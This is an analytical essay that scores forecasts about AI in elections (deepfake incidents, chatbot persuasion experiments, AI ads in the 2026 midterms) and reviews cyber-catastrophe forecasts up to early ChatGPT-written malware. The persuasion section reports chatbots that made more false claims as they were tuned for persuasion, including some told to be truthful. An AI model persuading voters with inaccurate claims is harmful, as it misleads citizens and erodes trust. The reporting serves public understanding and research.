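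IPIE's researchers classed 69% of the incidents as harmful, while Kapoor and Narayanan found that half of the cases they examined were not deceptive. Both findings can be true because content can be harmful without deceiving anyone. A pornographic deepfake can hurt a candidate even if every viewer knows it is fake. According to IPIE's announcement (2025), the team also built its database from media reports, and the 69% reflects how incidents were "portrayed". Journalists have much less reason to write about harmless uses, such as a party using AI to translate a leaflet. Nobody knew who was responsible in 46% of the cases, so any judgement about intent in those cases would have been a guess. Candidates and parties were responsible for another 25% and foreign actors for 20%.

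Estimates of how many elections AI touched vary even more. In May 2024 the Turing Institute reported AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, or 17%, according to TechInformed. By that October, the Kofi Annan Foundation's *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024) reported that experts had identified generative AI in nearly every national election since mid-2023. Researchers at the University of Girona found malicious use of AI in elections in almost half of the world's countries, according to Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries*. The different dates explain part of the gap, but different definitions probably explain most of it. One list includes a country for a single campaign poster with an AI background, while another counts only attempts to interfere.

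### New Hampshire and Slovakia

Two incidents did much to convince people that the forecasts were coming true. The first was the New Hampshire robocall of January 2024, which went to thousands of voters in a clone of Biden's voice. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, hired a New Orleans magician to make the audio, which the magician said took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. The call used one of Biden's catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey" (Ramer 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

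Kramer told reporters he didn't think he had suppressed turnout, and pointed to Biden's easy win (Fortune, 2024). The calls can't have changed the winner, but they could still have kept some people at home.

The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every criminal charge, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The League of Women Voters reported that a civil lawsuit ended in a court order against him after three companies involved in the calls had settled. PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

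The other incident was in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio clip appeared of a fabricated conversation in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reported that the clip spread through social networks and chain emails and that tens of thousands of people heard it. Štefan Harabin, a former president of the supreme court, shared it on Telegram, where he had more than 10,000 followers. Šimečka's party came second to Robert Fico's Smer. The Dial published *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) with a strapline saying that a digitally altered video had "swung" the election.

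A year later, De Nadal and Jančárik's *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) rejected that account as too simple. Many Slovak voters already distrusted institutions and sympathised with Russia, and politicians themselves helped to spread false stories, including deepfakes. They argue that focusing on the clip overlooks how many voters wanted what Fico was offering.

De Nadal and Jančárik didn't measure how many votes the clip moved, but a rough calculation supports their conclusion. Smer won by about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes. For the clip to have produced that lead, about 74,000 people would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer because of it, or twice as many Progressive Slovakia supporters would have had to stay home. If tens of thousands heard the clip, nearly all of them would have had to be Progressive Slovakia supporters who believed it and changed their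 vote. The audience may have been larger, though, since nobody knows how far the clip spread through private messages.

### Taiwan, India and Indonesia

Taiwan had the clearest case of a foreign operation using AI. Around the presidential election of January 2024, a fake recording circulated in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, who had already dropped out of the race, seemed to endorse another candidate. According to the analysis for the Munich Security Conference, Microsoft attributed the recording to a China-based operation. YouTube removed it quickly, and Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing most opposed, won. Forecasters were right that states would try this, but there is no sign that it worked.

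In India, parties used AI enthusiastically and often openly. They cloned the voices of candidates and dead politicians and translated speeches into many Indian languages. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, set up a tipline for suspected deepfakes, but most of the items people submitted had been edited without AI, Context reported.

In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accused of serious human rights abuses, campaigned with cuddly AI-generated cartoons of himself and won the presidency in the first round. Millions of people saw the cartoons, but measuring the danger of AI by counting deceptive deepfakes would leave them out, because nobody could have mistaken them for photographs. Kapoor and Narayanan think the cartoons were meant to soften his image, and add that they would have cost very little to draw without AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) likewise reports that creators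 often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Deceptive deepfakes were less common than journalists and fact-checkers had expected.

Nobody has shown that the cartoons won Prabowo any votes. He already led the polls, and the outgoing president's family supported him.

### Romania

Romania is the only country where a court annulled a national vote and mentioned AI. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23%. The president then declassified intelligence files that described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. About 25,000 accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and influencers received money to promote Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. The constitutional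 court annulled the election on 6 December.

The judges cited undeclared funding as well as AI, but they did not identify a deepfake or any other AI-made item that had misled voters. The evidence in the files concerns coordinated accounts, hidden payments and the way TikTok's recommendations spread the videos. A recommendation system is a form of AI, but the forecasters of 2023 warned about fabricated speeches and images. The evidence for the TikTok campaign is also open to dispute. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned courts against annulling elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

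### What the counts could have missed

The strongest reason not to be reassured by these numbers is that people found fakes only where they looked, and few looked at private messages. The study of Indian WhatsApp groups, one of the few that did, found very little AI content, but its sample was not nationally representative and it left out text messages and audio. The two fakes that caused the most alarm, in New Hampshire and Slovakia, were both audio.

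The counts also have gaps in languages and countries with few fact-checkers. Links (2025) concluded in *AI & 2024 Election Disinformation* that AI content was an important part of disinformation campaigns around Namibia's November 2024 election. A count that relies on international media could easily miss most of that content, and some of the ten countries where IPIE recorded no incidents may have had nobody recording them. The counts also concentrate on national votes, but Stockwell considers local elections riskier because fewer people monitor them and voters may have weaker opinions about the candidates. He told UKTN (2024) that even in countries with plenty of monitoring, researchers urgently need better access to the platforms' data.

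The lack of a measured effect doesn't show that the fakes had no effect. To measure a fake's effect on an election, researchers would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't, and nobody has done this for any of the cases above. Opinion polls usually have a margin of error of around three points, so they would not detect a fake that moved the vote by half a point, which can be enough to decide a close election.

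In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay argue, reasonably, that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, even poor data would show traces of it, such as results that differed sharply from the polls. They accept that subtler effects are possible. Romania's result did differ sharply from the polls and set off the kind of investigation they would expect, but the investigators mostly described accounts and money.

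So there is strong evidence against large effects but almost none about small ones. IFES, an organisation that supports elections around the world, warns in its announcement *Brave New Ballot* against becoming less vigilant because of the early evidence. That is fair advice about the future, but it doesn't change the evidence against forecasts of large effects in 2024.

### How the forecasts scored

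The clearest way to score the forecasts is to separate capability, use and harm.

| Level | What happened in 2024 | How the warnings did |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A magician could clone a president's voice for $1 | Right |
| Use | Reported incidents in 80% of countries with competitive national elections; about half of recorded cases deceptive | Right that it would be widespread, too pessimistic about its purpose |
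| Harm | Harassment and confusion, but no national result that anyone has shown AI changed | Too high for election results |

The World Economic Forum's forecast, as rewritten, required three countries to annul, postpone or rerun a national vote because of false information. Romania comes close to qualifying. Senegal's president postponed an election in February 2024, but because of a dispute over the list of candidates. With only one possible case, the forecast did not come true. If an auditor generously reads the Forum's "may" as a 40% probability, the Brier score is 0.16, a mild penalty that reflects the cautious wording.

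The score for Eurasia Group's forecast depends almost entirely on Romania. With "will" read as 95%, the firm scores a nearly perfect 0.0025 if the court's mention of AI is enough, and 0.90 if the court had to identify a particular fake. The stricter version is closer to what worried the firm's readers. The prediction of "political chaos on an unprecedented scale" was an alarmist error, because the evidence available in January 2024, including the research that the sceptics had cited, supported a forecast of widespread attempts but not a confident forecast of their success.

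The sceptics' forecasts of harm were closer to what happened. Simon, Altay and Mercier expected modest effects at best, and no one has found larger ones. But monitoring was weakest outside the rich democracies, where they were least sure of their forecast.

It is impossible to tell whether AI increased the spread of false information, as the public forecast in the Associated Press poll, because many of the people who spread AI fakes might otherwise have spread crudely edited videos.

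Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the least dramatic prediction, that people would "almost certainly" use language models to fabricate content. Meta's investigators found covert influence networks using generative AI to produce material, though Clegg described their gains as only "incremental". If "almost certainly" is read as 95%, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.0025, but the outcome was easy to predict.

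## Finding where the election forecasts broke

An AI fake can change the result of an election only if five things happen: somebody makes it, it reaches voters, they believe it, some of them vote differently or stay home because of it, and enough of them do so in one place to overcome the winner's margin. Most of the warnings from 2023 and early 2024 contained good evidence that people would make the fakes, but much less about the other four steps.

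### Five steps multiplied

As with capability, use and harm, the chance of a changed result is the product of the chances of all five steps. If each step has a 70% chance, a changed result has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). At 50% each, it has about a 3% chance. On the British analysts' scale, 70% is "likely" and 17% is "highly unlikely", so a forecaster who gives each step 70% should call every step likely but the result highly unlikely, even though it may feel likely too.

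Multiplying the estimates for each step can also mislead, for example when the forecaster overlooks another route to the same harm. It is still a good way to find where a forecast went wrong, because there is separate evidence for each step.

### Making a fake and getting people to see it

Fakes were cheap to make before generative AI. In May 2019 somebody slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to about three quarters of its normal speed, which made her sound drunk. Millions of people watched it on Facebook. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan called such things "cheap fakes" in a report that year. The 2024 cases would also have been cheap to make without AI, at a few hundred dollars each by Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate. Cost hadn't kept most would-be liars from making fakes, so lowering it further didn't produce the flood that many people expected.

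Reaching voters is harder. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) matched Twitter accounts to US voter records to study what those voters saw during the 2016 campaign. They found that 1% of these voters accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources, and 0.1% accounted for nearly 80% of the sharing. The people who saw the most from these sources were typically conservative, older and very engaged with political news.

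The voters a fake reaches most easily are those who follow politics closely, and they are the least likely to be persuaded because they have usually made up their minds. A forecaster who takes a fake's view count and applies an average voter's chance of being persuaded will therefore overestimate its effect.

The Twitter data is ten years old, though, and comes from a site where people mostly saw posts from accounts they followed. TikTok and similar apps show people videos from strangers, as happened during Romania's 2024 election. Money can also buy reach, as it did in the US in 2026.

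### Believing it and voting differently

People often believe fakes. A Utah Valley University study found that viewers rated deepfakes at least as credible as real videos, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. In a campaign, the candidate and the press can call a clip fake within hours, so belief may not last as long as it would in a study. Still, getting people to believe fakes was probably not the main obstacle.

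Changing people's votes was hard. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments in which campaigns had randomly chosen which Americans to contact by mail, by phone or at the door, and ran nine more themselves. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. The messages were mostly ordinary campaign material, and a shocking fake might do better. Still, most campaigns failed to find messages that worked, despite a strong incentive to do so.

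Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Some early contact also worked, but the effect faded before election day. Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2020) also found that advertising had little effect. They tested 49 political ads on about 34,000 people, and the average ad moved vote choice by less than one percentage point.

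The last step is to calculate how many votes a fake could change. In a state with 5 million voters, a one-point winning margin is 50,000 votes. If a fake reached 500,000 people and half believed it, just over 25,000 of those 250,000 believers, or about one in ten, would have to switch from the winner to the runner-up to overturn the result. If one in a hundred switched, the margin would move by 5,000 votes, or a tenth of a point. Some elections are that close, but a forecaster can't know in advance which ones, and the fake would have to spread in one of them and help the candidate who would otherwise lose.

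A fake that keeps people at home must affect twice as many voters as one that switches their votes, since a lost vote changes the margin by one and a switched vote changes it by two. A fake would need to affect far fewer people to change the result of a local election or a primary, where voters also know less about the candidates. The 2023 forecasts would have been more plausible if they had been about those contests.

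### The chatbot experiments

In December 2025, two large studies found that a conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions much more than most researchers thought possible. David Rand, a senior author of both, told Scientific American that the results go against the usual view that changing people's minds about politics is extremely hard.

In the larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference in average rating between this group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

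The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*), randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The conversations lasted three to five rounds. A fourth experiment dealt with a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, several of the same researchers compared AI with people who had a talent for persuasion, including world champion debaters, who had prizes of up to £1,000 and paid time to prepare (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9, mostly by writing more. Debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers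 held it to human length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

| Study | Participants | Shift right after the chat, on a 0–100 scale | What was left later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 British adults | About 9 to 12 points for the leading models | 36–42% after one month |
| Lin and colleagues | More than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians, 2,118 Poles | Up to 3.9 points in the US; about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after more than a month |
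| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 2,782 people surveyed again | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The American results are the most useful for the election forecasts. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. These shifts are several times the effect of a typical campaign ad but much smaller than those on policy issues or in the other two countries, probably because most Americans already knew what they thought of Trump and Harris.

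The most persuasive chatbots also made more false claims. In the 2025 study, the models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims, and telling them to do this raised their average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But when the most persuasive version of GPT-4o followed that instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with every setting tuned for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

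Lying doesn't seem to make these chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes seems to run out of accurate ones. Giving a chatbot information about the person it was talking to made it only slightly more persuasive, by less than half a point on average, although tailored messages were among the most common fears in 2023.

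Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

### Why a paid study is not a campaign

These experiments provide strong evidence about whether people change their minds once they are in a conversation, but very little about how many people would have such a conversation without being paid.

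Participants in the 2025 study talked to the chatbot for nine minutes on average, and the typical conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes. The 2025 participants stayed for about seven turns, though they needed only two to receive their fee, so they weren't only there for the money. But they had signed up to take surveys, and nobody else was competing for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, since it is unclear whether people would choose to sit through long political arguments with an AI outside a study.

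Voters in a campaign who hear from one side will usually hear from the other too, but participants in these experiments heard from only one. Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This may have made some people resist and others think harder about the arguments than they would at home, so its overall effect on the result is unclear.

Persuasion can also fade before the vote. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, so a campaign that persuaded people in the spring would have little effect left by November unless it kept talking to them.

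As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign got 5% of the other side's voters to talk to its chatbot, and each moved by 3.9 points, as Trump voters did. The average shift across all of the other side's voters would be about 0.2 points, or less than 0.1 if a third of it survived until election day. Those points are on a scale of preference, and only some of the shift would become votes. To make a real difference, the campaign would have to reach far more people or reach them much closer to the election.

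This could change if a cheap way to start millions of conversations removed the main obstacle, so forecasters who treat the paid studies as irrelevant risk a dismissive error. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 study that American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. They also argue that in mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message varies much more than its persuasiveness, so reach is the thing to watch. In earlier research, labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive.

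### The 2026 midterms as a second test

Most fakes had little reach in 2024, but in 2026 American campaigns paid to promote AI-generated ads. They spent $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter summarised in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Of these ads, 90% came from Republican-affiliated groups.

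The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted 33 AI-generated ads by May and 164 by early September (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*). By mid-October the count was 220 ads, with at least $137 million spent on them (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of the videos had no disclaimer that they contained AI material (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

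These numbers are probably too low. The Wesleyan researchers looked for ads that the news media had mentioned, ads with an AI disclaimer, and ads with visibly artificial images. Michael Franz, the project's co-director, said in its release *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that they catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses, since federal law and many states don't require labels. Ads with disclaimers are also easier to find than subtle ads without them, so the true share of unlabelled ads is likely to be above 70%.

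The sum Poynter counted for AI ads in the whole midterm campaign is large, but not compared with spending on other ads on the air. Advertisers spent about two and a half times as much, about $463 million, on US Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October, according to figures in the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026).

The best-known target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads about him within days. One showed him as a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary", according to PolitiFact. His opponent, Ken Paxton, released an ad in which a synthetic Talarico repeated the real one's remarks. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) found that the ad combined separate remarks, removed the context from some and altered some of the wording.

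An ad like Paxton's is hard to classify as real or fake, because the opinions were roughly Talarico's but he never gave the speech. Before the 2024 election, experts had warned that deepfakes would make candidates appear to say things they hadn't said (PolitiFact). Two years later this was a regular campaign tactic, but it came mainly from American political groups that bought airtime, and much less from the anonymous or foreign sources that dominated the warnings. The forecast was right that deepfakes would be used this way, but wrong about when and by whom.

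None of these figures measures votes, and there are reasons to doubt that the ads moved many. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that the right and left both seem to distrust AI, and that Paxton may have taken an unnecessary risk. FiftyPlusOne speculates in *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* that such videos are mainly for a candidate's online supporters and bring in followers and donations more than votes. That would explain why campaigns kept paying for the ads even if they persuaded nobody.

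### Why winning doesn't show that the fakes had no effect

A candidate can win despite losing votes to deepfakes, so a win doesn't show that the fakes had no effect. Suppose a candidate would have won by five points without the fakes and wins by two with them. The fakes reduced the candidate's margin by three points, enough to change the result of a closer race.

Campaigns also spend the most on attacking opponents who look likely to win, so the candidates who face the most fakes may be unusually strong. Someone who only compared winners and losers could even conclude that fakes help the candidates they depict.

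In Texas, the effect of the fakes is hard to separate from the effect of everything else voters saw. Over $112 million went into ads for the Senate race between 8 and 27 September, 82.5% of it from outside groups, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Talarico also responded to the fakes in his own ads. In one, he walked through a warehouse of televisions playing them, and another carried the line "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). If his response gained him as many votes as the fakes lost him, the net effect would be zero even though both changed votes.

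Comparing candidates across the country doesn't solve the problem. Because 90% of the AI ads came from one side, comparing candidates who faced them with candidates who didn't mostly means comparing Democrats with Republicans in a particular year. To separate the effect of the ads from the effects of party and year, researchers would need to show the ads in some randomly chosen places and not in others, which may require a campaign's permission.

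### What chatbots told voters

The midterms were also the first US national elections since the persuasion studies came out. Chatbots could have affected them without any campaign's involvement, by giving voters bad answers. But only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to Pew data cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). That is lower than a May poll suggested, in which 15% of 1,892 registered voters said they planned to ask chatbots for political information (Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). It is also low given that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day (Pew Research Center, 2026).

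The chatbots' answers were mostly good. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested six chatbots on conspiracy theories, identifying deepfakes and requests for deceptive images, such as a dumpster full of ballots. Bode and Groome call the chatbots' rejection of conspiracy theories promising. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave vague or hedging answers to 22% of them and Google's Gemini to 18%.

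Ordinary errors may matter more than propaganda here. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, found that answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, and less often in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Eight per cent of American adults is around 20 million people. If each had asked one such question, between one and two million would have received a wrong answer. The real number must be lower, since many will have asked about something else. Still, someone who gets the wrong deadline can lose their vote even if nobody tried to deceive them.

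Most people also weren't asking chatbots to persuade them. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that 5 to 18% of the queries in two sets of chatbot conversations were political, and that people asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for. Answering factual questions is quite different from following instructions to change someone's mind.

### Real footage dismissed as fake

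The five steps begin with someone making a fake, so they leave out harms that don't need one. Once people know that AI can produce convincing video, a politician can claim that a real recording is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend".

Politicians have dismissed authentic material as AI-generated. In 2023 recordings appeared in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. He said the recordings were AI-generated, but experts consulted by the news site Rest of World concluded that at least one was authentic. In 2024 Donald Trump and others called a photograph of one of Kamala Harris's crowds an AI fake, although many people had filmed the same crowd.

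The best evidence on whether the tactic works comes from Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024), who ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a scandal involving a real politician, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. The denial won back some support among participants who had only read about the scandal, but made little difference among those who had seen a video of it.

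That is moderately reassuring, but those participants mostly saw the videos before AI fakes became common in campaign advertising. People may trust video less after a year in which over 70% of the known AI ads had no label, so the experiments are worth repeating now. A forecaster could also draw a much better question from this than most of those asked in 2023, such as whether a candidate for national office will publicly call a recording fake and at least two independent forensic teams will then find it authentic.

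False claims that a real video is fake can also do harm outside elections. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for months after a stroke when he appeared in a New Year's video at the end of 2018. Some of his opponents said it was a deepfake. A week later, a group of soldiers attempted a coup and said the address had deepened doubts about his ability to govern. Later analysis found no good evidence of manipulation. The soldiers had other grievances, and Bongo's stiff appearance might have been enough to prompt them without any talk of deepfakes.

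### The slow loss of trust

People may also come to trust all information less, including what is true. In a 2020 study, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British people versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Few participants were fooled, but the deceptive versions left more people unsure what to believe, and those who felt unsure trusted news on social media less.

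Something similar may have happened in real campaigns. One interviewee told Michigan Public (2024) that the information people relied on was generally polluted during that year's elections, and that they "just started to give up". Election officials' main concerns were inaccurate AI content and damage to public trust, according to survey data that Lia Merivaki, a professor of government at Washington State University, presented shortly before the midterms, as Bode and Groome report.

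But trust was falling long before generative AI. In the 1970s, about 70% of Americans told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, and by 2016 it was 32%. A forecast that AI will reduce trust would therefore come true if the old trend continued. To test the effect of AI, a forecaster would have to predict a faster fall than before, or a larger one among people who see more AI content.

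Exaggerated forecasts about election fakes could cause some of the harm they warn about by making people doubt true information, even if no fake ever changes a result. In experiments with more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, advice on spotting falsehoods and news coverage of misinformation. All three made people more sceptical of true statements as well as false ones.

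## Checking forecasts of cyber-catastrophe, from the 1990s to AI agents

People have forecast a cyber-catastrophe for 35 years, so these forecasts have a much longer record to check than those about election fakes. In that time hackers have never paralysed a country for long or killed large numbers of people. That is a good reason to doubt the newest warnings, but AI agents now let people attack faster and more cheaply, and attacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026.

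### How large a catastrophe would be

NotPetya is the most expensive cyberattack so far. In June 2017 hackers from Russian military intelligence hid a destructive program in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. Inside a company, the program copied itself from computer to computer and permanently scrambled the data on them. It soon reached multinationals with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and put its losses at up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the White House estimated the total at more than $10 billion.

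Some researchers set the threshold for a catastrophe ten times as high. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about AI risks and counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The first two criteria are clear, but nobody could check the third.

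| Event | Cause | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military hackers | More than $10 billion |
| Theft from the crypto exchange Binance, 2026 | Hackers | $6.3 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Faulty update from a security company | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Equipment and software failures | $4–10 billion in the US |
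| Threshold in the MIT and Queensland survey | | More than $100 billion |

The Binance figure comes from the Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026), which calls the theft the largest robbery in history. The theft moved money from one owner to another, while NotPetya destroyed data and stopped work. Two of the other events had no attacker, so an outage that costs billions doesn't by itself show that a forecast of a cyberattack came true.

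Ordinary cybercrime also adds up to large sums. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, cites government research that puts its cost to UK organisations at £14.7 billion a year. That is nearly twice the cost of NotPetya. Enough small crimes will eventually total $100 billion, so a forecast of catastrophe needs to be about a single attack or a linked campaign.

### The electronic Pearl Harbor

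In 1991 Winn Schwartau warned Congress of a cyber-catastrophe but didn't say when it would happen, so nobody can prove the forecast wrong. That year he also published *Terminal Compromise*, a thriller about a foreign plot to wreck American computer systems.

Officials soon faced an attack that seemed more serious than it was. In February 1998 hackers broke into US military networks while the Pentagon was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. The hackers turned out to be two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli who had coached them.

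In 2002 the US Naval War College and the consultancy Gartner ran an exercise to find out what a "digital Pearl Harbor" would take. They concluded that the attackers would need about $200 million, five years of preparation and the intelligence resources of a state. This was a rare attempt to estimate the difficulty of such an attack, since most warnings only described the damage. AI could make the estimate out of date, because it depends on how much skilled labour an attacker has to pay for.

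The later warnings were more vivid. In *Cyber War* (2010), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and Robert Knake imagined an attack that blacks out cities, sets refineries on fire and kills several thousand Americans within about 15 minutes. In an October 2012 speech, Leon Panetta warned of derailed passenger trains, poisoned water supplies and a power grid down across large parts of the country. His main real example was much milder. Two months earlier, hackers had wiped more than 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which kept pumping oil.

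Panetta's speech was a warning rather than a forecast, because he said that these things *could* happen and was asking Congress to revive a cybersecurity bill that had stalled that summer. The kinds of target he warned about were reasonable. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for a few hours. Ten years later, according to Constantin, a failed attack on Poland's energy grid could have cut off 500,000 people, and the UK and the EU blamed Russia's security service. But no cyberattack has come close to killing as many people as the attack on Pearl Harbor, which killed about 2,400 Americans.

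### Two critics

Thomas Rid, a political scientist, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war must be violent, force an enemy to do something, and have a political purpose. He found no cyberattack that met all three conditions. In his view, hackers working for states were doing sabotage, espionage or subversion by new means, and cyber war was highly unlikely in the future too.

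Rid has been right so far, but his definition of war makes his forecast easier to satisfy. NotPetya cost $10 billion, and he can still call it sabotage rather than war. His record is evidence that cyberattacks rarely kill people, but it provides very little evidence about how expensive they can get.

Sean Lawson, a communications researcher, asked in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011) whether societies fall apart when their infrastructure fails. He studied blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of cities in the Second World War, and found that panic and collapse were rare. About 50 million people lost power in the 2003 blackout, and most of them coped. Blackouts end and storms move on, but an attacker can come back the next day and hit the repair crews' computers as well, which weakens the comparison.

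### Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the best test of these arguments. Russia had some of the world's most capable hackers, who had already cut Ukraine's power twice and released the NotPetya malware there, and the war gave it a strong reason to use them. In January 2022 Politico ran a headline suggesting that an invasion "could redefine cyber warfare". Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, worried that malware would spread from Ukraine to Poland and draw NATO into the war.

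The predicted cyberattacks did accompany Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. About an hour before the invasion began, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe to a Viasat satellite. Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks on Ukrainian organisations by early April.

Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment examined the military effect of Russia's cyberattacks in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, published in December 2022. He concluded that the destructive attacks might have helped modestly in the first days of the invasion, but did negligible damage after that compared with missiles and artillery. Russia's hackers spent more effort on collecting intelligence, which also brought little military benefit. Bateman gave several reasons, including Ukraine's strong defence and help from foreign governments and companies.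 He also argued that cyberattacks could influence a war of that size only if they came at a pace Russia seemed able to keep up for a few weeks at most.

The forecasts of crippling cyberattacks in 2022 were right that hackers would attack but exaggerated the harm they would do. But hackers did cause a large disruption later, in December 2023, when they knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest mobile operator, for several days. Ukraine is also weaker evidence about criminals, or about states that want to avoid open war, because an army that can hit a power station with a missile has less need to hack it.

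Bateman's point about pace matters most for AI. If Russia's attacks faded because skilled people ran out of time and prepared targets, software that does much of their work could remove that limit.

### The chatbot that writes malware

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within weeks the security company Check Point found people on criminal forums sharing malicious code they had made with it. One of them said his script was the first he had ever written.

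In February 2023 the software company BlackBerry published a survey of 1,500 people who run IT departments, 51% of whom expected a successful cyberattack "credited to ChatGPT" within a year. Unlike most warnings of the time, this one has an event and a deadline, although "credited" is vague and 51% is again a share of respondents, not a probability. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, disagreed that same month, arguing that the chatbot couldn't produce working malware for someone who lacked the skill to write it.

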